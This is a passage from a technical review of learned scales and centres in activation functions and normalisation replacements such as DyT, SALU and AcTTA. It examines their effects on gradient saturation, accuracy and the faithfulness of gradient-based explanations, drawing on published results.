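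A starting value of 0.5 worked for most models, but large language models needed more care. For each width, meaning the number of channels in the residual stream, Zhu and colleagues looked for the starting values that gave the lowest training loss:

| Width | α before attention | α elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The number of layers made almost no difference. A smaller α keeps more inputs near the nearly linear middle of tanh at the start of training, but these experiments selected for low loss and did not measure saturation.

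DyT has no learned centre inside the tanh. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, added one in Derf, the closest published match to φ(a(z − c)):

Derf(x) = γ · erf(αx + s) + β

The function erf is an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution. In the notation used above, a = α and c = −s/α. The whole layer uses one α, initialized to 0.5, and one s, initialized to 0. Learning s brought only small gains, and giving each channel its own s added almost nothing.

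Chen and colleagues also tested fixed shifts in image classifiers that still learned the scale α. Shifts of up to 0.5 in either direction did little harm, but training failed at 2 and −2 for all three activation functions they tried. Learning α could not undo the shift, because scaling has no effect on an input of zero. With a shift of 2, tanh has only 7% of its maximum slope at that input.

### SALU and the retained derivative

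Zaied's Saturated Adaptive Linear Unit (SALU) also replaces normalisation layers, but it flattens more slowly than tanh. It has a learned height S and a learned width W:

SALU(x) = S · x / √(W² + x²)

slope = S · W² / (x² + W²)^(3/2)

SALU's output levels off at S and −S, and its slope at zero is S/W. The width W acts as an inverse scale, a = 1/W, and the centre stays at zero. Far from zero, SALU's slope falls as the inverse cube of the distance, while the slope of tanh falls exponentially and the slope of erf falls even faster. The table shows each function's slope at u as a fraction of its slope at zero, where u is x/W for SALU and the scaled input for the others.

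| u | tanh | erf | SALU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.018 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0000001 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.000000008 | almost 0 | 0.001 |

The slow decline makes SALU easier to rescue from saturation, but changing W alone still cannot raise the slope above 0.385 · S/|x|.

Zaied derives how the output responds to each parameter:

∂SALU/∂S = x / √(x² + W²)

∂SALU/∂W = −S · x · W / (x² + W²)^(3/2)

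In saturation, the rate for the height S approaches 1 or −1, so training can always adjust it. The rate for the width W falls with the square of the distance, because an output that has levelled off at S contains almost no information about W. The software learns the logarithms of S/W and 1/(SW) rather than S and W themselves. Both keep a nonzero gradient in saturation, but Zaied shows that this gradient contains information only about the height. Changing the parameters cannot recover information about the width that is missing from the output.

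By default, S and W both start at √10, about 3.16, which gives a wide curve with a central slope of 1. To measure how saturated a trained layer is, Zaied uses the retained derivative D:

D = average of (1 + x²/W²)^(−3/2)

D is the activation function's average slope over a layer's inputs, divided by its slope at zero. It is close to 1 if nearly all inputs lie in the steep middle and close to 0 if nearly all lie in the flat ends. The same definition works for any function that is steepest at its centre. For a tanh unit whose inputs are all at z = 4, D is 0.0013 with a = 1 and 0.42 with a = 0.25.

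Zaied measured D in one version of ResNet-18 trained on small images from 100 classes. The median D across its 20 SALU layers was 0.94, and 15 layers had at least 95% of their inputs between −W and W. In two layers, fewer than 25% of the inputs lay in that range. Training had evidently placed most of the inputs to those two layers well into the curved or flat parts of the activation function.

Training narrowed the curves, even though the median D was high. By the end of the same run, the median W had fallen from 3.16 to 0.49, and the median slope at zero had risen from 1 to 2.38. D stayed high because most layers' inputs were small even compared with these narrow widths. D is also a limited measure, because an average of 0.94 can hide a few inputs with almost no slope, and a very large W pushes D towards 1 simply by making the function linear.

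Zaied also builds activation functions from SALU. One of them, SWALU, computes x · (1 + SALU(x))/2, which starts out similar to SiLU. Far below zero, its slope approaches (1 − S)/2, so the function is flat there only when S = 1, its starting value. In the trained ResNet-18, the median S in these functions was 2.37, which implies a slope of −0.68 for inputs far below −W, so the gradient there is nonzero but has the opposite sign.

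### Adding a centre to a finished network

Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *AcTTA*, add calibration to networks that have already been trained. Their aim is test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts itself to new conditions, such as blurred images, without labels or its original training data. They replace an activation function φ with:

g(x) = φ(x − c) + [λ₋ + (λ₊ − λ₋) · σ(β(x − c))] · (x − c)

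The centre c moves the activation function's threshold. The parameters λ₋ and λ₊ add slope on the negative and positive sides, and σ blends smoothly between them. Because c, λ₋ and λ₊ all start at zero, where g equals φ, adding g leaves the network's behaviour unchanged until adaptation begins.

Suppose a feature normally gives a ReLU a pre-activation of 1, but blur lowers all its pre-activations by 2. The ReLU then receives −1 and outputs 0. Setting the centre c to −2 restores the original output of 1. A small positive slope λ₋ on the negative side would pass back a gradient, but the output would be slightly negative instead of 1. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that slope changes alone cannot correct a shifted input.

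The extra slopes still help in learning the centre. At the start, a ReLU below its threshold gives c no gradient. However, the derivative of the output with respect to λ₋ is (1 − σ(β(x − c))) · (x − c), which is −0.73 at x = −1 with β = 1. Once λ₋ has moved away from zero, c receives a gradient too. The centre can therefore be learned from a flat region, although the adaptation procedure still has to push c in a useful direction.

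If batch normalisation comes directly before the activation function, its shift can absorb c completely, since g depends only on x − c. Kim and colleagues also suspect an overlap, because one of their convolutional networks adapted best with the batch normalisation parameters frozen.

### Shifting or hardening a gate

In AdaShift, the shift depends on the input. Cai, in *AdaShift*, defines the activation function as:

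AdaShift(x) = x · σ(x + Δ)

To compute Δ, the network averages each channel over the whole image and applies layer normalisation to the averages. Δ therefore depends on all the channels, so a strong response elsewhere in the layer can open or close this gate. If Δ counts as a constant, the slope is:

σ(x + Δ) + x · σ(x + Δ) · (1 − σ(x + Δ))

A positive Δ can open a nearly shut gate. At x = −4, for example, a shift of 2 changes the slope from −0.05 to −0.30. Nothing in the formula favours steeper gates, so a negative Δ can also close an open one. At x = 1, a shift of −5 reduces the slope from 0.93 to 0.04. Cai also tried combining the shift with a learned scale inside the gate, but this worked worse than the shift alone.

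λ-GELU, which Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *λ-GELU*, study, has a learned scale that can only make a gate harder:

λ-GELU(x) = x · Φ(λx), with λ ≥ 1

The function GELU(λx)/λ is ordinary GELU at λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows. Because λ only rescales the input and output, the linear layers on either side can absorb it. The slope at x is GELU's slope at λx, so raising λ from 1 to 3 moves the slope at x = −1 closer to zero, from −0.083 to −0.012.

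Hardening also weakens the gradient for λ itself, which is x² · φ(λx), where φ here is the normal density. At x = ±1, this gradient falls from 0.24 at λ = 1 to 0.004 at λ = 3. Pérez-Corral and colleagues therefore kept the starting values of λ between 1 and 2.

The hardening is intentional because many tools for compressing networks or proving properties about them work best with ReLU. Pérez-Corral and colleagues train with a smooth gate for the first quarter of training, then raise λ steadily until ReLU can replace the function with little disruption. A learned or scheduled scale can thus be used to harden a gate, which is the opposite of using it to restore gradients.

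### Attention

As with logits, adding the same constant to all attention scores does not change the attention weights, but scaling the scores does. In the earlier example of a head with two keys and a score lead of 8, multiplying the scores by 0.25 raises the derivative with respect to the lead from 0.0003 to 0.026 and lowers the weight on the favoured token from 0.9997 to 0.88. The weights that produce the head's queries or keys can absorb this scale, so here too calibration mainly affects how training proceeds.

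Wang, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Escaping the Gradient Vanishing*, tried a more drastic change in a small image model. One of their versions applies a sine to each score before softmax, which confines the scores to the range from −1 to 1. The largest attention weight is then at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest. With 1,000 tokens, no token could receive more than about 0.7% of the attention. They also considered normalising the scores first, but thought this was only a partial solution because the scores are distributed differently for each image.

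Two newer designs leave the scores alone and change how the head uses the softmax weights. Duvvuri and Dhillon (2025), in *LASER*, take the exponential of the value vectors before averaging and the logarithm afterwards:

LASER = log(softmax(QKᵀ) · exp(V))

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values. For two tokens with single-number values v₁ and v₂, let p be the attention weight on the first token. Its score then affects the output at these rates:

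standard attention: p(1 − p) · (v₁ − v₂)

LASER: p(1 − p) · (e^v₁ − e^v₂) / (p · e^v₁ + (1 − p) · e^v₂)

Duvvuri and Dhillon show that the LASER rate approaches 1 − p when e^v₁ is much larger than e^v₂. The gradient then survives when p is small but still vanishes when p is close to 1. The formulas give these values for a lead of 8 in either direction:

| Weight p on the first token | v₁ − v₂ | Standard gradient | LASER gradient |
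|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 |
| 0.0003 | 10 | 0.0034 | 0.88 |
| 0.9997 | 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9997 | 10 | 0.0034 | 0.0003 |

LASER therefore helps when the neglected token has the larger value, but worsens the problem when the favoured token does. It also changes the head's output, which behaves like a smooth maximum of vⱼ + log pⱼ over the tokens, so a token with little attention can dominate if its value is large enough.

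As motivation, Duvvuri and Dhillon report that about 80% of attention weights in a 2.2-billion-parameter language model were below 0.001. This alone is weak evidence of saturation, because their language-model experiments used sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a uniform head would give each token a weight just below 0.001. The 20% of weights below 10⁻⁷ are stronger evidence, since only large score differences can produce them.

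Self-Adjusting Softmax targets the favoured token instead. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adjust Softmax*, multiply each softmax weight p by its own score z. The derivative of the product with respect to that score is:

p + z · p(1 − p)

When p is close to 1, the derivative is also close to 1. For scores of 8 and 0, it is 1.002 for the favoured token, compared with 0.0003 for ordinary softmax. When p is close to 0, both terms of the derivative still vanish unless z is very large. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

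The new weights no longer add up to 1, and they can be negative. The default version therefore replaces the multiplier z with a number between 0 and 1:

(z − min(z_min, 0)) / (max(0, z_max) − min(z_min, 0))

Here z_min and z_max are the lowest and highest scores in the row. This normalisation removes much of the benefit for the favoured token. If the highest score is positive, its multiplier is always 1. The derivative of its weight is then p(1 − p) again, or 0.0003 in the example, as long as backpropagation also passes through the maximum. The derivation of a gradient close to 1 applies only to the version without this normalisation.

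## What calibration does to accuracy

Designers have mostly judged calibrated functions by accuracy. A gain in accuracy does not show that calibration reduced saturation, because calibration can also limit activation size, reduce overfitting or stabilize training.

### Dynamic Tanh against normalisation

Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which replaces each normalisation layer with γ · tanh(αx) + β, performs roughly as well as normalisation. Zhu and colleagues trained each model once with normalisation and once with DyT, mostly using the settings that suited the normalised original. The baseline was layer normalisation, except in the LLaMA language models, which use RMSNorm, a variant that rescales values without subtracting their mean.

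| Task | Model | Measure | Normalised | DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | ViT-B | Accuracy (%) | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet classification | ViT-L | Accuracy (%) | 83.1 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet classification | ConvNeXt-B | Accuracy (%) | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet, pretrained without labels | ViT-L (MAE) | Accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Image generation | DiT-B | FID (lower is better) | 64.9 | 63.9 |
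| Image generation | DiT-XL | FID (lower is better) | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Language modelling | LLaMA 7B | Training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Language modelling | LLaMA 70B | Training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 Large | Validation loss | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| DNA classification | HyenaDNA | Accuracy (%) | 85.2 | 85.2 |

The results don't include the spread between runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance. DyT did less well in preliminary tests on ResNets, older convolutional networks that use batch normalisation.

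Zhu and colleagues also tested DyT with the tanh removed or replaced. Removing the tanh and keeping the scale α left a linear layer, which cannot saturate, and ViT-B reached 61.0% on ImageNet before training diverged. With a hard tanh, which cuts values off at −1 and 1 and has a slope of exactly zero beyond them, ViT-B reached 82.2%. DyT evidently needs a bounded output and can train despite the flat regions that come with it.

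Removing the learned scale α but keeping the tanh lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 82.5% to 81.1%. During training, α first fell and then rose. Outside language modelling, starting values of α between 0.5 and 1.2 generally worked well, but ViT-L trained with labels diverged above 0.6 unless the learning rate was lower. The scale therefore helps keep training stable, regardless of its effect on the finished network's gradients.

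### Scarce and plentiful training data

DyT can differ much more from layer normalisation in small experiments. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style language models on 1 to 118 million tokens, with three runs per setting and 5,000 training steps. The table gives the change in validation loss when DyT replaced layer normalisation (negative numbers favour DyT) and the share of DyT inputs that were saturated after training. Verma counts an input as saturated if |αx| exceeds 2, where tanh has at most 7% of its maximum slope.

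| Parameters | Loss, 1M tokens | Loss, 10M tokens | Loss, 118M tokens | Saturated, 1M tokens | Saturated, 118M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64M | −27.3% | +5.9% | +18.8% | 49% | 23% |
| 124M | −9.6% | −12.3% | +12.8% | 47% | 19% |
| 354M | +4.3% | −24.1% | +13.4% | 49% | 33% |
| 1.3B | +2.1% | −1.8% | +10.4% | 39% | 24% |
| 3.78B | +1.7% | not run | +27.9% | 50% | 80% |

The 27.3% gain comes from a model that went through its million training tokens about 160 times. With layer normalisation, the model memorised them, reaching a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.8. With DyT, the training loss was 2.47 and the validation loss was 6.82, which is still poor. DyT acted as a regulariser here, limiting how closely the model fitted its training data.

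With 118 million tokens, the models saw their data only once or twice, and DyT was worse at every size. Verma interprets this penalty as excessive regularisation. As evidence, Verma added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to the 64-million-parameter model with layer normalisation. A dropout rate of 0.5 gave a loss of 4.30, close to DyT's 4.31, but similar losses can have different causes. Doubling the training steps cut DyT's penalty from 18.8% to 10.6%, so slow learning accounts for some of it.

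The share of saturated inputs predicts DyT's effect only weakly. A threshold of 43% correctly separated gains from losses in 9 of 12 combinations of model and data size, but when Verma tested thresholds on model sizes left out of the fitting, they were right only half the time. Saturation predicted failed training better. In nine runs of Llama-style models with parts removed, at least 50% of inputs were saturated in each of the four runs that collapsed, and less than 50% in each of the other five.

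These results don't contradict the ties that Zhu and colleagues found. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 29 tokens per parameter, while Verma's models trained on fewer than two. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the starting value of the scale, α, for language models. The best starting values for widths of 2,048 and 4,096 channels were between 0.2 and 1, whereas Verma's 3.78-billion-parameter model, which is 3,072 channels wide, ended with an average α of 1.77. An unsuitable scale may explain some of that model's 80% saturation.

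### The starting scale

Verma also varied the starting value of α in a vision transformer with 5.2 million parameters, training it once per setting on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

| Setting | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 72.4 |
| DyT, α = 0.1 | 71.8 |
| DyT, α = 0.3 | 78.7 |
| DyT, α = 0.5 | 81.2 |
| DyT, α = 1.0 | 64.9 |
| DyT, α = 2.0 | 44.3 |

According to Verma, a lower α means stronger saturation and therefore more regularisation. For a fixed input, however, the formula implies that a lower α means weaker saturation. At x = 3, tanh(αx) keeps 92% of its maximum slope with α = 0.1, 18% with α = 0.5 and about 0.002% with α = 2.

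This can't be determined from the saturation figures, because Verma reports only losses and accuracies for the different starting values of α. Both α and the inputs change during training, so a network that starts with a small α could end up with larger inputs and more saturation. The inputs do affect saturation, since the 3.78-billion-parameter model had an average learned α of 1.77 with both amounts of data, but its saturation was 50% with one and 80% with the other.

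A simpler explanation is that a small α weakens the signal. Near zero, tanh(αx) is almost equal to αx, so the layer's outputs are small at first and the network may learn slowly. This would also produce the high training losses that Verma takes as a sign of saturation. In the 64-million-parameter language model with a million tokens, the training loss was 4.68 when α started at 0.5 and 1.56 when it started at 3.

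The result at α = 2 is hard to reconcile with Verma's reading. If a larger α only relaxed the regularisation, accuracy should approach the 72.4% reached with layer normalisation, but it was 28 points lower. It seems more likely that the network started out too saturated to learn well. This is a guess, because there was only one run per setting and no measurement of saturation.

The best value also depends on the model and data. With a million tokens, the 64-million-parameter language model did best at 0.5 and 1, improving on layer normalisation by about 34%. With 118 million tokens, it did best at 3, the highest value tested, and was still 15.5% worse than layer normalisation.

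### SaluNet

Zaied compared SALU, the slowly flattening replacement for normalisation, with other layers in a small vision transformer. Zaied used GELU throughout and ran each setting three times. The results below are the mean and standard deviation of accuracy for a running average of the weights.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 91.43 ± 0.31 | 68.66 ± 0.13 |
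| RMSNorm | not reported | 67.86 ± 0.36 |
| DyT | not reported | 65.32 ± 0.49 |
| SALU | 91.39 ± 0.21 | 70.39 ± 0.41 |

SALU was 1.7 points more accurate than layer normalisation on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and no more accurate on CIFAR-10. Zaied chose the best epoch by its accuracy on the test images, which probably makes all these figures somewhat too high.

DyT's gain of 8.8 points in Verma's vision experiment may largely reflect a baseline with too little protection against overfitting. Zaied's transformer with layer normalisation reached 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 19 points above Verma's baseline. The two models differ in size and training, but Zaied's training included random crops and other standard safeguards.

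SALU's five-point lead over DyT is the best sign in these results that gentler saturation helps, since both functions are bounded. But Zaied used only a convolutional network to measure how much slope SALU keeps. The two functions also started with different widths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shape of their flat regions.

For convolutional networks, Zaied tested each layer in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, once with ReLU and once with SWALU, the gated activation function built from SALU. Each figure is again the mean of three runs.

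| Layer | With ReLU (%) | With SWALU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 80.68 | 81.13 |
| Group normalisation | 80.75 | 82.53 |
| RMSNorm | 80.54 | 82.39 |
| DyT | 79.93 | 81.42 |
| SALU | 80.37 | 83.02 |

With ReLU, SALU was no better than batch normalisation. The full design, SALU with SWALU, gained 2.3 points over the usual batch normalisation and ReLU. Group normalisation, which normalises groups of channels within each image, came within 0.5 points of the full design when it used the same gate, so most of the gain does not depend on replacing normalisation with SALU.

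Learning SALU's height and width added at most 0.9 percentage points to accuracy. Accuracy was 82.16% when both were fixed, but those runs also started with a narrower curve, so the difference could come from the starting shape.

SALU had a much larger advantage when training used very few images per step. In single runs with eight images per step, the full SALU design reached 80.69% accuracy and batch normalisation with ReLU reached 67.90%. Batch normalisation has to estimate means and variances from those eight images. SALU and the other three layers in the table need no such estimates, so this advantage is not evidence about saturation.

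On ImageNet, SaluNet reached 79.59% accuracy in a version of ResNet-50 and 80.12% in a ViT-B/16, each in a single run without a matched baseline. Zaied cites higher published results, including 80.86% for a normalised ResNet-50 and 82.5% for ViT-B with DyT, but the training conditions differed. SaluNet's runs show that it can train at this scale but don't show that it improves accuracy.

### A learned centre under changed test data

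In AcTTA, Kim and colleagues adapted the centre c separately from the other parameters, which allows a closer look at it. The test images had 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. Kim and colleagues adapted the trained networks by making their predictions more confident, as in the earlier method Tent. WRN-28 is a convolutional network with batch normalisation, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer with layer normalisation. The main results are averages over three runs.

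| Parameters adapted | Error of WRN-28 on CIFAR10-C (%) | Error of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.52 | 62.10 |
| Scale and shift of the normalisation layers (Tent) | 18.51 | 53.85 |
| The same, plus c | 18.21 | 53.89 |
| c alone, ten times the learning rate | 17.50 | 61.56 |
| c and the two slopes, ten times the learning rate | 17.03 | 55.30 |

In the convolutional network, recomputing the batch normalisation means and variances on the test images alone lowers the error to 20.61%. Learning c lowers it by another 3.1 points. Moving the centre therefore helps, but much less than recomputing the statistics, which also recentres the pre-activations.

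The advantage of c over Tent is harder to credit to the centre, because the learned shift in batch normalisation can have the same effect. The difference may instead come from the higher learning rate, which Tent cannot safely use. In a related network on CIFAR100-C, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 images, Tent had an error of 51.57% and AcTTA 34.56%. Kim and colleagues attribute AcTTA's stability to gradients that do not vanish on the negative side of the activation function, which would be a benefit of less saturation, but their comparison measures error rather than gradients.

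In the transformer, c alone did almost nothing. Layer normalisation already recentres every token, which leaves little bias for c to correct. The slopes helped more, especially when combined with the normalisation parameters.

### The case for one-sided saturation

The strongest evidence against treating saturation as a defect comes from *Tanh Works Better With Asymmetry* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023), by a different group from the one behind AcTTA. Batch normalisation normally comes before tanh and keeps its inputs centred on zero. Moving it after tanh in a convolutional network raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.5% to 74.11%, averaged over three runs.

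The better network was also more saturated. The average distance of tanh's output from zero was above 0.7 in almost half of the better network's layers and below 0.5 in every layer of the conventional network. Most channels had settled near one limit, some near −1 and others near 1, so a whole layer looked symmetrical even though its individual channels were not.

Reversing the order changes more than saturation, since the next layer now receives normalised inputs. Two further experiments kept the conventional order:

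- Removing weight decay from batch normalisation let the channels drift to one side and raised accuracy from 69.5% to 72.22%. As Kim and colleagues gradually restored the decay on the shift parameter, asymmetry and accuracy fell together.
- A shifted function, tanh(z − 1) + tanh(1), built the asymmetry in. Its outputs range from −0.24 to 1.76, so it squeezes negative inputs into a narrow band and gives positive ones more room, much like ReLU.

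With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the shifted function reached 73.87% accuracy, compared with 64.95% for ordinary tanh in the same position, 70.93% for tanh before batch normalisation and 73.68% for ReLU. It beat tanh before batch normalisation in 10 of 11 combinations of network and dataset. More asymmetry did not always help, since a shift of 1.5 lowered average accuracy from 84.15% to 80.56%.

Kim and colleagues mainly credit the asymmetry, which makes tanh act like a one-sided function such as ReLU. They also credit sparsity, meaning most values are close to zero and a few stand out. If a channel usually outputs about −1, batch normalisation after tanh moves that value close to zero, and the rare other values carry the signal. In networks with the reversed order, stronger weight decay on batch normalisation increased both sparsity and accuracy.

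But accuracy can also rise without more sparsity. In the conventional network without weight decay on batch normalisation, the sparsity score fell from 0.718 to 0.288 while accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues conclude that asymmetry matters more than sparsity. A unit with one flat side can stay nearly constant for most inputs and respond to the rest, which is useful. Calibration would weaken this ability if it kept every input in the steep middle. Hao's counting LSTM also became more accurate as its gates saturated.

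### Asymmetry without a positive average

Because ReLU and GELU are asymmetric, their outputs are mostly positive and average above zero. A later study, *Rethinking Activation Functions* (Peng, Zheng and Liu, 2026), separated this side effect from the asymmetry itself by subtracting the average after the activation function. In small controlled models, this slowed learning at first but led to a lower final loss.

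The mathematics of a simplified case suggests why. If a linear layer receives activations with mean μ and the designer subtracts b from each, the curvature of a squared-error loss contains the term:

(μ − b)² · 11ᵀ

Here 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Setting b = μ removes the term and minimizes the maximum curvature, which generally makes gradient descent more stable.

Larger models also benefited, but only slightly. GPT-2 Small, trained on the OpenWebText corpus for 300,000 steps, ended with a loss about 0.01 lower. A ViT-Base trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs ended with higher test accuracy despite a higher training loss.

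This is compatible with the 2023 result, because subtracting a constant after an activation function lowers its average output but leaves its slopes and flat regions unchanged. Batch normalisation after tanh similarly recentres the output of units that have already saturated on one side. Networks plausibly benefit from a one-sided response whose output averages zero, but Peng and colleagues did not measure saturation.

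### Where the gains come from

DyT can replace normalisation because its activations are bounded, though it mostly just matches the baseline. The bound also appears to cause the regularising effect. In Verma's 64-million-parameter model, a hard tanh reduced the loss by 33.4% with a million tokens but increased it by 25.6% with 118 million, and DyT showed the same pattern. Large gains over layer normalisation are therefore most likely where the baseline overfits, and ordinary dropout or data augmentation might produce similar gains.

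Easier optimisation better explains why AcTTA tolerates high learning rates and why subtracting the average output helps. It probably also explains much of the benefit of DyT's learned scale, because that scale tracks the spread of the inputs as a normalisation layer would.

Reduced saturation is the explanation with the weakest support. It could explain SALU's lead over DyT and the collapse at α = 2, but neither experiment measured the slopes that would confirm it. The shifted tanh result counts against it, because accuracy improved when typical inputs moved towards a flat region, where saturation is greater. A direct test would train the same network with several fixed scales, repeat each run, and report the retained derivative alongside accuracy.

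## What calibration does to interpretability

Calibration could be useful if it makes a network easier to analyze, even if accuracy doesn't change. But people mean different things by "more interpretable". Some mean gradient survival, where the gradient no longer vanishes during backpropagation. Others mean faithfulness, where attribution scores match the effects of intervening on the network. Others mean clarity, where people find the attribution maps readable and convincing. Calibration directly affects only gradient survival.

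### Gradient survival, faithfulness and clarity

In a single tanh unit, gradient-based attributions are more faithful when more of the gradient survives. At z = 4, with a baseline of zero, gradient times input recovers 0.5% of the unit's output at a scale of 1 and 55% at a scale of 0.25.

In a larger network, a gradient that hasn't vanished can still give the wrong contribution for an input. Take the function 3 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) at x = 1. Both ReLUs are on, the output is 1 and the gradient is −1, so gradient times input gives x a score of −1, as if x lowered the output. But setting x to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the true contribution is +1. Calibration doesn't help here, because neither unit is in a flat region. Sarpong and Commey likewise rank gradient shattering, which leaves gradients large but erratic, as a stronger failure than saturation.

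Clarity can also improve without much change in faithfulness. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained image classifiers normally, adversarially (on images altered to fool the network), and adversarially with an extra block that blurs an early layer's feature maps and adds the result to the originals. They showed saliency maps to 65 graduate students experienced in computer vision, who rated on a five-point scale whether each map sufficiently explained the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first and recorded how far accuracy fell, with a larger drop indicating a more faithful map.

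| Measure | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

The ratings cover images from both datasets. Adversarial training raised the ratings by about a point, while faithfulness barely changed and accuracy fell by ten points. The adversarially trained networks resisted attacks far better, but a saliency map doesn't show that. With integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the blurring block lowered faithfulness from 0.31 to 0.28.

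### Training for better explanations

A literature search found no study that trains a calibration in front of an activation function specifically to make backpropagated explanations usable. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from studies that changed something else or had another purpose.

The closest in purpose is a method from Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*. During training, they whiten a layer's features z:

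whitened z = Σ^(−1/2) · (z − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the features over a training batch and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula resembles a(z − c), with a matrix in place of the scale. Its purpose is to remove correlations between features, which Karkehabadi and colleagues blame for blurred saliency maps, and it is applied before the classifier rather than before an activation function. The method also masks the quarter of the input with the smallest gradients and adds a penalty if the network's prediction changes.

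On MNIST, masking the highest-scoring pixels step by step gave an area under the accuracy curve of 5,353 for a normally trained network, 4,459 for one trained with masking alone and 3,707 for one trained with SaliencyDecor. A lower area is better. The three networks' accuracies were within 0.1 points of one another. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 94.59% accuracy with normal training, 95.12% with SaliencyDecor and 81.40% with whitening alone.

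Karkehabadi and colleagues report no masking result for whitening alone, so the improvement could come entirely from the other parts of the method. It also may not reflect a better gradient. A network that has learned to ignore a quarter of its input depends more on the rest, so masking the rest would hurt its performance more, regardless of how well the saliency map ranked the pixels.

*Beyond Softmax* (2025) avoids any conflict with accuracy by training a separate sigmoid branch for heat maps and leaving classification to another branch. But the heat map then describes the sigmoid branch, which may not use the same evidence as the classifier.

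One can also calibrate the explanation and leave the network unchanged. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) addresses the reverse of the vanishing-gradient problem. Attribution patching extrapolates from a steep point into a flat region, so it overestimates the effects of large interventions. The remedy is to run a few real interventions, fit a single scaling factor to them, and multiply every estimate by it. For interventions of size 8, this raised R², the share of variation in the real effects that the estimates account for, from 0.818 to 0.960. At size 5, where the raw estimates were already good, R² rose from 0.943 to 0.963.

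A single multiplier corrects the size of the scores but not their order. It also can't correct the score of a component whose gradient has vanished, since zero times any number is zero.

### Dynamic Tanh in the SCALAR benchmark

One interpretability study, *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), has used Dynamic Tanh (DyT). The researchers fine-tuned a four-layer language model to replace layer normalisation with DyT. The model had 216,000 parameters and had been trained on Shakespeare. They then examined how densely the features of one sparse autoencoder influence those of another later in the model. A sparse pattern of influence is easier to read as a circuit.

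Their benchmark scores each connection between two features with integrated gradients, using five steps from a baseline of zero. It keeps only the strongest n connections and measures the KL divergence between the cut-down model's output and the original's. Repeating this for many values of n gives a curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer connections are enough to approximate the original output.

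Fillingham and colleagues compared ordinary TopK autoencoders with two alternatives. Jacobian autoencoders penalize the derivatives of downstream features with respect to upstream ones. Staircase autoencoders let later layers reuse the features of earlier layers. The table shows the reduction in area compared with TopK, so positive numbers mean sparser connections.

| Autoencoder | Part of the model | Reduction in area | Reduction per possible connection |
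|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | Feed-forward layer | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Staircase | Feed-forward layer with DyT and skip connection | 19.2% | 59.7% |
| Staircase | Whole transformer block | −29.5% | 63.2% |

These figures compare autoencoder designs. Fillingham and colleagues did not run the benchmark on a matching model with layer normalisation, so the results do not show whether DyT makes features interact more sparsely.

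They chose DyT because its derivatives are easy to compute. It treats each channel separately, so each output has a derivative with respect to only one input, whereas in layer normalisation every output depends on every channel. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, they estimate that the derivatives of one layer take up 3 MB with DyT and 768 MB with layer normalisation. This saving makes analysis more convenient, but it is unrelated to the magnitude of the derivatives.

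Saturation could mislead the training of a Jacobian autoencoder. Its penalty falls when a derivative shrinks, whether the connection is weak or merely passes through a flat part of tanh. The benchmark partly guards against this by measuring the effect of removing connections. Jacobian autoencoders beat TopK in the two middle layers but did worse in the first and last. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that poor tuning of the penalty is one reason.

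### Smoothed versions of ReLU

There is more evidence on softplus, a smoothed ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

The slope of softplus is σ(βz). β scales the pre-activation by a fixed amount, and the factor 1/β restores the size of the output. A smaller β gives a larger gradient when z is negative. At z = −1, the slope is 0.29 with β = 0.9, 0.007 with β = 5 and 0.00005 with β = 10. The soft gate σ(z/0.3), which Satkiewicz used only in the backward pass, is the slope of softplus with β ≈ 3.3, so it would be the true derivative in a network trained with that softplus.

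Researchers adopted softplus mainly because they were worried about curvature. A slight change to an image can switch many ReLUs on or off and transform the saliency map, whereas the slope of softplus changes by at most β/4 per unit of z.
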